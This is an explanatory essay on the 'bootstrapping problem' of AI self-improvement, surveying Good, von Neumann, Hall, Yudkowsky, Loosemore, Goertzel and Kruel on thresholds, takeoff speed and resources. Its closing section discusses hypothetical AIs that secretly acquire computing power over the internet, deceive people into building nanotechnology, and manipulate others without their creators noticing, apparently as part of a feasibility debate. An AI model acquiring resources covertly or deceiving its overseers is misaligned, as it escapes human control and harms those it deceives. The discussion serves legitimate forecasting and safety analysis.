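# Continuous and threshold paths from narrow to human-level AI, and the bootstrapping problem

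## Narrow AI, strong AI and the bootstrapping problem

The bootstrapping problem is a puzzle about how artificial intelligence could reach human level by improving itself. Many forecasts of very powerful AI rest on self-improvement: an AI works on its own design, the better design does the same work better, and the gains build on one another. The puzzle concerns the start of that process. Three sentences state it:

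1. An AI becomes strong only by improving itself.
2. Improving an AI takes intelligence and resources that only a strong AI has.
3. At the outset there is no strong AI.

"Strong" here means able to match people across the whole range of intellectual work. The first sentence looks plausible because a mind seems too complicated for anyone to write by hand, and the second because AI research is expensive and some of the hardest work people do. If all three are true, strong AI never arrives.

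The name comes from the image of a man trying to lift himself by his own bootstraps. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reports the objection as "a kind of 'Catch 22'" and credits it to another computer scientist, J. Storrs Hall. In Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, a pilot can be excused from combat missions for madness only if he asks, but asking proves that he is sane.

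The reasoning is valid, so anyone who expects self-improvement to help produce strong AI has to reject one of the first two sentences or read it more loosely. Rejecting the first means that something besides the AI, most obviously people, does some of the improving. Rejecting the second means that an AI below human level can already do useful work on AI, and that it or somebody else can pay for that work.

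### Two meanings of "strong AI"

Narrow AI, also called weak AI, is competent at some tasks but not across the range of human intellectual work. A program that only plays chess is narrow, however well it plays. Strong AI, as forecasters use the term, matches people across that range. It is also called "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses a finer scale: "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The range between an average human and the most intelligent one is wide, and a machine within it might or might not be useful to an AI laboratory.

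In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" differently, for the thesis that a computer running the right program really is a mind and can literally "understand" (as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). His weak AI is the more cautious thesis that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, because they let researchers state and test hypotheses precisely. Forecasters instead classify systems by what they can do. They would count a machine that could do every job people do as strong AI, even though, on Searle's view, it might understand nothing.

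Only the forecasters' sense of "strong AI" is relevant to the bootstrapping problem, which depends on whether a system can produce a better design. Chalmers likewise stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

### What counts as self-improvement

Programs have long altered themselves, but mostly in ways that have little to do with the bootstrapping problem. Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels. Self-modification changes a program's code without making the program better, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Ordinary self-improvement tunes a program to its task, as when a genetic algorithm breeds and selects candidate settings, but the easy gains soon run out. Recursive self-improvement requires a system to improve its own ability to improve itself.

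One of Yampolskiy's examples shows how demanding this standard is. A program that makes other programs run faster, when applied to its own code, might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more, so it does not qualify. Buying more memory does not qualify either, because it makes a system no better at improving itself. The system would have to engineer a faster type of memory. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that met the standard.

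A self-improving system might rewrite its own code or build a separate successor to take over the work. Yampolskiy doubts that this difference matters much, because little of the original code would survive after a few rounds of self-improvement. He therefore describes the system as trying to create a different system that achieves the same goals better. He distinguishes more sharply between *direct* recursive self-improvement, in which the system itself is responsible for every modification, and the *indirect* form, in which people and AI improve AI together or several AI systems collaborate to do so.

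By that standard, ordinary AI research is already a limited case of the indirect form, since scientists use steadily better software to write better AI. But Yampolskiy declines to call it self-improvement while the scientists themselves stay the same. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a similar question in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), replying to a commenter who argued that progress in chips is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. To test how much the computers contribute, Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment. He asked how far the next generation of chips would fall behind if Intel's engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much the engineers would speed up if they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, with none of 2018's knowledge. Larger effects would suggest a stronger feedback loop between computers and chip design. Yudkowsky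 did not work at Intel and could not supply the numbers.

The strict catch-22 applies to direct self-improvement. In indirect self-improvement, people can do whatever the AI cannot yet do, so the open question is how much of the work they must still do.

### From Turing's child machine to Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a machine that starts weak and grows is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950) asked how to program a computer to pass for a person in conversation. He estimated that about sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. As a faster method, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would need little mechanism, and then educating it.

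Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. A human experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then design another and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to heredity, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

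Turing also addressed a smaller, related problem: how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules already determine how it will react to anything. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold temporarily, and offered the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. He also asked whether a machine could be "supercritical", like an atomic pile large enough for a single neutron to set off a growing reaction. This is close to the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of a critical size above which machines can build machines more complex than themselves.

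Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that ten people spend two months studying seven aspects of the subject, the fifth of which was self-improvement. They thought that "a truly intelligent machine" would probably engage in it, which suggests that intelligence comes first. But their opening paragraph also lists getting machines to "improve themselves" among the problems on which one summer might bring a significant advance, without suggesting that the machines must already be intelligent. The proposal therefore leaves the order unsettled. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported that attempts to build an indefinitely self-improving system had consistently failed and that sceptics had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

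The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for runaway self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. This would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

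Chalmers supposes that people design a machine more intelligent than they are. The machine is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any they could design. Since the machine is itself one that people designed, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to that machine and to each one after it. The crucial assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

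The self-improvement loop begins above human level. Chalmers says that Good's reasoning supports only the step from AI+ to AI++, and that the arrival of AI+ "needs independent support". He begins with two arguments for how AI might first reach human level. Engineers might emulate a brain, and since evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, people should be able to produce it too. Neither argument involves an AI improving itself. Good also did not expect self-improvement to produce the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both.

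Later accounts change how capable an AI must be to start the feedback loop, but people still have to build an AI that reaches that level. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, says the loop begins once an AI is better at AI design than the team of programmers that built it. This requirement is narrower than Good's because the machine needs to excel at only one kind of work. Chalmers allows that a system well below human level overall could in principle set off the same sequence if it could improve itself or design better systems, though he adds that it is not obvious that any such system will exist.

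### Ability and resources

The second sentence of the puzzle combines two separable requirements. One is ability, since it takes intelligence to make intelligence. Hall made this complaint in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), where he called many stories of an overnight leap "circular" because they seem to assume superhuman abilities at the starting point. He argued that the hard part of programming is deciding what a program should do and how to organise it, which draws on the full range of mental abilities. Yampolskiy's version concerns self-understanding. Just as a squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, the least complex system capable of recursive self-improvement may be too complex to understand itself. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron of the tall tales.

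The other requirement is resources, since even a very clever AI needs chips, electricity, and money to pay for both. Hall points out that a self-improving AI would need the same capital, power and space as any other enterprise. The blogger Alexander Kruel, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, adds that it could not rely on its improved self to gather the resources needed for the improvement.

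The bootstrapping problem can arise from a lack of resources, as with a brilliant program confined to one old computer, or from a lack of ability, as with a mediocre program in a rich company's data centre. Solving one version may therefore not solve the other, since a generous backer can pay for everything without making the AI any better at research.

### Continuous, fast, or possible at all

Arguments about self-improvement often run together whether progress is continuous, whether it is fast, and whether self-improvement can start in the first place. A simple equation helps to keep these apart. Let I be the capability of the best AI, h the progress per year that people achieve by their own efforts, and a(I) the progress per year that AI of capability I adds, given the machines and money at its disposal:

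dI/dt = h + a(I)

Whether self-improvement can start depends on a(I) when I is low. In the strict catch-22, a(I) is zero below human level, and h is also zero because people's efforts alone do not lead to strong AI. The right-hand side is then zero, so capability does not change. If h is above zero but a(I) is still zero, AI advances only as fast as people can improve it.

The size of the right-hand side determines the speed of progress, but progress can be fast without being discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines a discontinuity as a switch to a new mode of growth, which appears as a step either in capability or in its rate of change. If a(I) grows with the square of I, for example, growth is hyperbolic: the curve is smooth but in theory passes every level within a finite time. According to the essay, world economic output has followed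 the same pattern over the past 10,000 years. On that scale the industrial revolution looks sudden, although it fits a single trend.

For this reason the essay uses "continuous" rather than "slow" to describe one common view of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in the essay, thinks very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. He thinks the gap between AI that produces 50% economic growth and AI that produces 100% is likely to be years. Progress could be much faster than that and still be continuous, as long as it had no jump. Other things being equal, the continuous path may reach human level sooner, because AI speeds up the research along the way instead of only at the end.

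The term "discontinuity" can mislead here because it has another use. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes a singularity hypothesis as predicting that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. That kind of discontinuity does not require a sudden jump in the quantity, since a smooth but steep rise could disrupt human affairs just as much.

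The LessWrong essay treats Good's argument as giving a sufficient condition for very rapid growth: once a machine is above human level in every relevant ability, a(I) is large. The argument doesn't establish what a(I) is below that level, or whether it is above zero.

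## The view that self-improvement works only above a threshold

Good's argument begins with a machine that already surpasses people. Many writers have supposed that below some threshold, each gain an AI makes on its own design is smaller than the last and the process soon stops, while past the threshold each gain makes enough further gains possible to keep the process going. On this view, the AI's own contribution a(I) in the equation dI/dt = h + a(I) stays near zero until capability reaches the threshold, and then rises sharply.

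### Von Neumann's critical size

The idea predates any serious attempt to write self-improving software. In December 1949 John von Neumann lectured in Illinois on machines that build machines, and the lectures came out in 1966 in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He wanted to know whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. He used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved an object's activities are, whatever its internal structure.

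Two opposite answers seemed obvious to him. One was that a product is always less complicated than its maker. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, as well as instructions for assembling it. The other was that a product can be as complicated as its maker, or more so, because organisms produce others like themselves, and over evolutionary time simple organisms have had far more elaborate descendants.

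Von Neumann tried to settle the matter with a machine that he could specify completely on paper. It floats among a plentiful supply of simple parts and has three components:

- a constructor, A, which reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine;
- a copier, B, which makes two copies of any description;
- a controller, C, which has B copy the description, has A build the machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the finished product.

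When this machine is given a description of A, B and C together, it builds another A, B and C that carry a copy of the description. The machine can therefore reproduce, although none of its components can do so alone. If the description also includes an extra device, D, the offspring will contain D even though its parent had only the description of it. A random change to the description can also pass to later generations, as a mutation does.

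Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build others of equal or greater complexity, a process that, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum number of parts was in the millions, and he admitted that the idea would stay vague until someone defined complication properly. A later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, gives each entity a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases this rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring. It also proves that a threshold exists.

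Some arguments against self-improvement still assume that a maker must be more capable than what it makes. Yampolskiy presents one as a short proof. Suppose that a program cannot solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But the proof works only if a program's present abilities include those of everything it might become. A program that needs a century of rewriting before it can solve a problem is much less useful than a successor that solves it in a minute.

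Von Neumann's machine builds from a description that it does not write itself. Device D appears in the offspring because someone, or a random mutation, added it to the description, whereas a self-improving AI would have to invent D. The critical size shows how a threshold could arise, since components that cannot reproduce separately can do so in combination, but it is not evidence of a threshold for design.

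In a 1966 passage that appears in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky set two requirements for a program that could improve itself substantially. It needed at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement. Minsky saw no reason why a machine could not meet them. But the programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, which is von Neumann's degenerative case applied to design instead of building. Minsky expected rapid evolution once people had written programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement. Yampolskiy quotes a further sentence in which Minsky called this point a "threshold" and said it was hard to tell how close it was.

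### The bootstrap fallacy

Minsky's requirements sound modest, but forty years later no program had met them. Sceptics called the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agreed in 2007 that many particular learning programs could not improve themselves without limit, but he asked whether any possible one could. He called the hypothetical level of ability at which a program can do so "universality", a term from the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can.

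Universality is different from both human-level intelligence and speed. Suppose people build an AI equal to themselves. That AI could presumably build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either the people or the AI could build a better one. Hall calculated from Moore's law that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would run a thousand times as fast. It would read a book in a second and complete a college course in ten minutes, but if its learning had a ceiling, it would only reach that ceiling sooner.

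One argument against universality is that any learner fast enough to be useful is too specialised to be universal. Any finite set of examples fits countless rules, so a learner has to favour some patterns over others. This preference is its inductive bias. A strong bias makes learning fast in one area but poor elsewhere, while a weak bias leaves too many possibilities to search.

Evidence from animals also seems to support the sceptics. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species has a clear ceiling, and chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. People also learn in fixed phases, such as the one for language, and then settle into a fairly stable adult understanding. Nobody has observed runaway self-improvement in a person's intelligence.

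AI research up to 2007 had done no better. Programs that learned from experience could do so only within an area their designers had defined beforehand. More general programs gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. Automatic programming, the most obvious route to a program that extends itself, was a strong field until about 1980 and then largely disappeared.

### How AM and Eurisko ran out of steam

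Sceptics most often cite two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Hall finds this ironic, because they came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted. The earlier one, AM, was an experiment in mathematical discovery. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute its power to a large body of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some steered the program towards promising topics, experiments, hypotheses and definitions, while others scored the results for usefulness and interest. AM added its discoveries to its vocabulary of concepts and could then explore them for further discoveries.

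*Doug Lenat’s source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts that AM started from set theory and arrived at prime numbers. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that superintelligent machines seemed close when AM appeared in 1976, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

AM stalled because its heuristics suited the field it started in. Its discoveries led it into new fields, where it needed powerful new heuristics and could not find them. Lenat and Brown traced part of its early success to the programming language Lisp. AM's concepts were short pieces of Lisp code, and Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to the code for one sensible concept often produced another. Most small changes to a heuristic, however, produced a useless one.

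Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could explore heuristics themselves, so in principle it could invent the rules that AM had lacked. It produced new ideas in chip design and unorthodox strategies for Traveller, a game of space combat. Those strategies won national competitions two years running, even after the rules changed. Lenat left the program running at night and checked it in the morning. According to LessWrong's entry on Eurisko, he occasionally removed errors and unpromising heuristics by hand. Because the program relied partly on this pruning, it is a case of indirect self-improvement in Yampolskiy's sense. Even with Lenat's help, it too eventually stopped making progress.

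AM and Eurisko are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain why it succeeded and failed. Such studies are now possible because enthusiasts found the source code in a Stanford archive after Lenat's death in 2023. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* includes a report that a user has run Eurisko again with almost no changes.

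AM's failure suggests how a threshold might work. Each discovery gave the program more to search through without making it better at searching. A system like this stalls when its problems get harder faster than its methods improve, but one that could improve its methods fast enough would keep going. This is probably the best reason to expect a threshold, because it explains both why some systems would stall and why others could keep improving. But AM and Eurisko both stalled, and they would have done so whether or not any machine could keep improving.

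### Hall's case for universality

Hall first cites evolution as evidence that a system can avoid stalling as AM did. Evolution faces the same difficulty as AM, because each structure it builds gives it a larger space to search. Judging by AM, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall infers that some technique keeps narrowing the search as complexity grows, and that programmers might adapt it for software once they understand it. That is plausible, but evolution also had billions of years and vast populations, so it may have succeeded partly by searching more. Evolution also fits Minsky's requirements poorly, since it has no understanding of its own workings.

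A second argument comes from mathematics. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction that can find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out in full, but nothing seems to prevent closer and closer approximations. Hall concludes that no theorem could show that learning must stop at some fixed level. This argument doesn't establish how much computing each further step would take.

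Yampolskiy reports a result by Mahoney that looks less encouraging. It concerns algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a given output. The complexity of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because anyone with the first version can recreate the nth by running the process n times. The only new information is the number n, which takes about log n digits to write. A sealed-off program therefore gains almost no information by rewriting itself.

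An AI that receives no new information can still gain a great deal of skill. Yudkowsky gives an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and in three days it was far better than the best human players. Everything it learned followed from the rules, which fit on a page. Mahoney's limit does not apply to an AI with access to data and experiments, because it keeps receiving new information.

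Hall argues that universality is possible, and he finds the scientific community the most compelling example of it. Each scientist has a limited memory, learns slowly, ages and dies, but science as a whole has none of these limits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. It has even led people to ideas that contradict their inborn sense of the world, such as planets spinning through empty space with no fixed up or down. Hall also uses the example to answer the argument from inductive bias. One scientist may be stuck with the wrong bias for life, but a community can try many biases and eventually find one that matches some part of reality. Since a machine with human-level intelligence could stand in for a scientist, a group of such machines could stand in for the community.

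Hall also says that science and technology have improved exponentially, which is more doubtful. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argues that scientific progress is linear. MIRI quotes him as saying that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress has been linear, though he blames human bureaucracies. Linear progress can continue forever, so Chollet's objection doesn't rule out universality. But if he is right, a system could be universal without ever undergoing an intelligence explosion.

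### A slower takeoff

Hall suggests that the average individual may fall just below the threshold. He says that research scientists need an IQ of about 140, and that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers, a proportion that would have given an ancestral tribe plenty of innovators. He wonders whether a speeded-up AI with an IQ of 100 would merely get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. Hall acknowledges that IQ tests do not measure inventiveness, so these numbers are only suggestive. He also doubts that one brilliant mind would be enough, because an individual can become set in its ways even without the limits of human memory and lifespan.

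His answer is that people must first raise AIs from ordinary human level to the level of research scientists, and that there must be a community of such AIs before self-improvement can feed on itself without limit. He therefore expected takeoff to be slower than writers such as Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom feared. People take years to grow up and about a decade more to become experts. Scientific communities need time to develop a theory, engineers need more time to apply it, and early versions would be incomplete and full of bugs. He expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, a forecast that AI coding has since overturned.

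Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet gives a reason to doubt that a community is necessary. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four strong players. Yudkowsky thinks this shows how badly human minds combine, since speech carries so little of what each person is thinking. A single larger mind might do the work of Hall's community without that loss. Hall allows for something like this when he says there may be a more elegant mechanism than a group of human-sized intellects. If there is, his main reason for expecting a slow takeoff is weaker, although the years of testing and debugging would remain.

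Hall's later argument that stories of an overnight leap are circular follows from the same view. In a 2009 Foresight Institute essay, he estimated that about 30,000 people were working on the problem, so one new human-level AI would add only one more researcher. To overtake the field overnight, it would have to be far better than those researchers on its first day, before self-improvement could have made it so.

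Yampolskiy's "Catch 22" version makes the stronger claim that self-improvement cannot start without more-than-human ability. This is his reading of Hall, whose essay does not use the phrase or support so general a claim. Hall imagines 30,000 human-level AIs taking over from the researchers and growing, at the very most, to the equivalent of about five billion people within a decade. These AIs improve themselves from a human-level start, so Hall rejected the strict catch-22. He was objecting to the speed of the overnight stories and to the idea of a lone AI behind them.

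### Seed AI

The overnight stories usually begin with a "seed AI", a term Yudkowsky coined in 1998. In a 1999 mailing-list message, he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its overall architecture. It redesigns itself, uses the resulting higher intelligence to do so again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or learns to build new infrastructure quickly.

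Some people have taken the word "seed" to imply something very small. LessWrong's entry on the term describes a program that would probably start with "minimal intelligence" and progress to human level and beyond. Such a program would face the full bootstrapping problem.

Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2002 that a seed AI does not avoid the challenge of general intelligence "by bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". He thought self-improvement would help only once the AI had some intelligence to apply, and he conceded a "chicken-and-egg limit" on relying on an AI's intelligence to help build that AI. In a message from the same year, Yudkowsky (2002) estimated that building general intelligence would take about 80% of the effort, making it self-improving 10%, and making it friendly the remaining 10%.

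He expected the balance between programmers and AI to shift in stages. At first, the AI would do no more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Next it would improve a few small components, judging its success by simple measures that the programmers supplied. Later it would take over a significant share of the work while the programmers still provided nearly all the creativity. Eventually it would make the same kinds of improvement as they did, but less well.

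The threshold lies somewhere beyond these stages. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder. If each rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next, progress can continue without the programmers. He said that nobody knew where the threshold was, and that it might even come before general intelligence, since evolution had managed without any. In 2006 he told the computer scientist Eric Baum that many of his opinions had changed since 2002, so the scheme is best read as an early position. It still shows that someone who believed in runaway self-improvement did not expect a weak program to start it.

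In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a more definite threshold. They argue that an explosion has one absolute prerequisite, an artificial general intelligence smart enough to understand its own design. A general household servant would not qualify, even if it met the minimum standard for general intelligence, because it might be no use in an AI laboratory. The explosion would begin when a qualified machine started doing research there. Until then, progress would be "just growth as usual", limited by how fast and how deeply people can think.

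Yampolskiy points out that people have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, and still do not understand how it produces their intelligence. Human-level intelligence might therefore be too low for a system to understand its own design. He also suggests that the threshold could rise. As a system grows more complex, it may need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself, and a system that began with complete self-knowledge could lose it by improving. An artificial system has some advantages over a person, since its designers can document it and it can run experiments on copies of itself. It also needs to understand only enough to find the next improvement.

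Loosemore and Goertzel ask what would happen once a self-understanding, human-level machine existed. They deliberately leave out how AI would reach that level, and treat whether anyone can build such a machine as a separate debate, which is the important one for the bootstrapping problem.

Sceptics who consider bootstrapping a fallacy say that every learning program so far has stalled. Hall, Yudkowsky, Loosemore and Goertzel agree, and they expect weak systems to keep stalling if left to themselves. Unlike the sceptics, they think people can build a system strong enough to keep improving itself. None of them expects the AI to reach that threshold on its own. In Hall's account, people bring the machines up to research level, and in Yudkowsky's, programmers do most of the early work. Loosemore and Goertzel assume that a research effort has already succeeded.

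Even if the threshold view is right, it does not produce a catch-22. Someone who holds it can largely accept the second sentence of the puzzle but not the first, because human researchers can improve AI while it is below the threshold. There would be a catch-22 only if human researchers also stopped making progress before AI reached the threshold.

### The chimpanzee argument

The most familiar evidence for a threshold in nature is the difference between people and chimpanzees. According to Hall, their lines separated about five million years ago and their genes are still almost the same. Yet people live all over the planet, while there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals are a closer comparison. Their brains were 10% larger than modern humans', but their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years, and they disappeared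 from Europe within 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival. (Hall warned that some of this information was already out of date.) He thinks that results this different require a difference in kind, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would explain them.

In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky uses the comparison somewhat differently, to argue that a large gap in intelligence brings a large gap in power over the world. He says anyone who argues that AI cannot far surpass people should therefore explain why the same argument does not prove that people cannot far surpass chimpanzees.

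Chollet thinks this gives the brain too much credit. In the passages MIRI quotes, he says that human intelligence lies mostly outside the skull, in language, books, tools and institutions. Children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have faced few intellectual challenges. Yudkowsky replies that the brain evolved in a world where other people were always present, so it may need their company to develop, just as the visual cortex needs light. We can't tell from this need how much of a person's intelligence is stored in the surroundings.

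Neither culture nor the brain alone can explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not grow up to talk or do science. People 50,000 years ago had roughly the brains that people have now, but they had no farms, cities or writing. Most of the gap has opened since then, and Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2002 that the runaway growth of human knowledge took place with an essentially constant brain.

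A simple calculation shows how a small difference in ability could lead to such a large one in results. Suppose that each generation discovers c units of knowledge and passes on a fraction r of everything it has inherited. If K is the stock of knowledge in one generation, the stock in the next is

K′ = rK + c

When r is below 1, knowledge levels off at c/(1 − r). A species that passes on half of what it inherits ends up with two generations' worth of discoveries. At 90% it ends up with ten, and at 99% with a hundred. At 100% the stock never stops growing. (The fraction r is an example of a feedback multiplier, the size of each round of growth divided by the size of the one before.)

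This model has a threshold at r = 1, but ability does not jump there. A species at 99% and a species at 100% are almost equally good at teaching their young, yet after enough generations the second has vastly more knowledge. The model is far too simple to describe human history, but it shows that Hall cannot safely infer very different minds from very different results. The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that something began to accumulate in the human line but not in the chimpanzee line, though we can infer little from it about how large a change in the brain was needed to start this.

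Chimpanzees are also a poor guide to how AI would fare below a threshold of its own. Engineers can keep improving an AI system that would stall if left alone, whereas nobody was trying to make chimpanzees more intelligent. An AI trained on human writing also starts with much of the knowledge people have accumulated over thousands of generations, while a chimpanzee inherits almost no knowledge.

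## The view that self-improvement cannot pay for itself

An AI might be intelligent enough to improve itself but lack the resources to do so. Alexander Kruel raised this difficulty in November 2011, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, in response to people who expected an AI to become vastly superhuman soon after it first existed. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* gives a common example of this scenario, in which an AI works out that molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) would benefit it most, and begins by gaining access to other computers over the internet for extra computing power.

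### Kruel's argument

Kruel starts from the premise that self-improvement takes resources. The AI has to gather them with its current intelligence, because the improved intelligence does not exist yet. For example, if the next version needs twice as many chips, the present version has to buy them, even though the next version might be much better at raising money.

How much this matters depends on how hard the resources are to get. With advanced nanotechnology, an AI could make its own hardware. Without it, Kruel thought, an AI would have to work through existing industry, for instance by buying shares in chip makers and getting them to produce more or better processors. It would need people for many tasks, and it would need the support of the whole world economy to create new computing hardware.

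Kruel also considered whether the AI might invent nanotechnology itself and trick people into building an assembler, a machine that builds things from molecules. He thought this would be very difficult because high-end factories depend on many suppliers, and people would ask questions and become suspicious. Deceiving all of them would take a worldwide conspiracy, which the AI could not yet run because it would still be collecting the resources it needed to become that clever.

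Elsewhere in the essay, Kruel suspected that as intelligence increases, further improvement takes more computing power and the next important discovery becomes harder to reach. If so, a rational AI might decide that more intelligence was not worth the resources. It could pursue its goals with the intelligence it had, or use the resources for something else, such as better sensors.

Kruel concluded from this that the AI "would have to acquire new resources slowly". This is weaker than a catch-22, because an AI that gathers resources slowly can still eventually gather enough for an improvement, and the improved version may gather them faster. Kruel's objection applies to an explosion that takes days but does not rule out one that takes decades.

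Kruel's argument also allows for weak AI becoming strong. The AI in his argument is already a general intelligence, and he expected people to build it through a long, painstaking process of improving expert systems, which are programs that are good at one specialised task. So the argument bears on the bootstrapping problem only if we apply it to less capable systems than he had in mind.

Much of the difficulty also comes from secrecy. The AI Kruel describes has to manipulate people without its creators noticing. An AI whose owners want to improve it doesn't have to trick anyone into building a chip factory, because the owners can order the chips.

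### The 2012 restatement

Kruel returned to the subject in March 2012 with *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, which argued against treating the Singularity Institute as the best charity to support. He listed five conditions for a dangerous intelligence explosion. Fast self-improvement had to be logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default outcome once general AI exists, and people had to develop general AI quickly.

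Kruel's resource argument falls under the condition about economics. He used antimatter to illustrate the difference between physical and economic possibility. Half a gram would make a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but producing it would take two billion years at the rate he cited. He then observed that making chips for mobile phones already takes billion-dollar factories, and argued that an AI would need either the help of a whole technological civilisation or control of advanced nanotechnology.

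He added that money would not solve the problem by itself. Running a company takes practical knowledge, contact with real people, feedback and, above all, time. An AI could not build another Intel or Apple within a few years without its creators noticing.

Kruel multiplied the probabilities of his conditions together to argue that an intelligence explosion was less likely than it seemed. The commenter gwern objected that this counted some conditions twice, since anything economically feasible must already be physically and logically possible. Splitting a claim into enough pieces, each slightly uncertain, can also make almost anything look unlikely. Kruel accepted the point about double counting, so the economic condition has to be judged on its own.

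To show how much a mind depends on the society around it, Kruel imagined sending 100 leading scientists and military strategists back in time to defeat the Roman empire. He doubted they could do it, even with machine guns, because they would run out of ammunition and their knowledge would not help them make more. In this analogy, the scientists stand for the AI's initial resources, the guns for the supercomputer it runs on, and the Romans for present-day society.

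One reader replied that Spanish conquistadors in Mexico had climbed a volcano to collect sulphur for gunpowder and had put local people to work. Another, Bugmaster, answered that gunpowder was much easier to make than a computer chip. A modern engineer in ancient Rome who enslaved a whole continent would still need at least a century or so to make a processor. The first reader suggested that an AI might think fast enough to have thousands of subjective years to plan. But a third reader pointed out that the century in Bugmaster's example was the time other people would need to act, and faster thinking would barely shorten it.

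This exchange supports Kruel on one important point, that knowing how to make something is different from having the means to make it. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a related distinction between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. An AI that rewrites its own software might gain intelligence overnight, but it couldn't gain some kinds of techne until somebody built the equipment.

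The Roman example wrongly assumes that the AI lives in a society without the industry it needs. Rome had no chip factories, but an AI developer today can buy from existing ones. gwern wrote that the AI would find a civilisation that "exists and is there for the taking". Buying from that civilisation is easier than taking from it. Dependence on the rest of the world would hold an AI back only if others refused to supply it, or if its plans needed technology far beyond what anyone could make.

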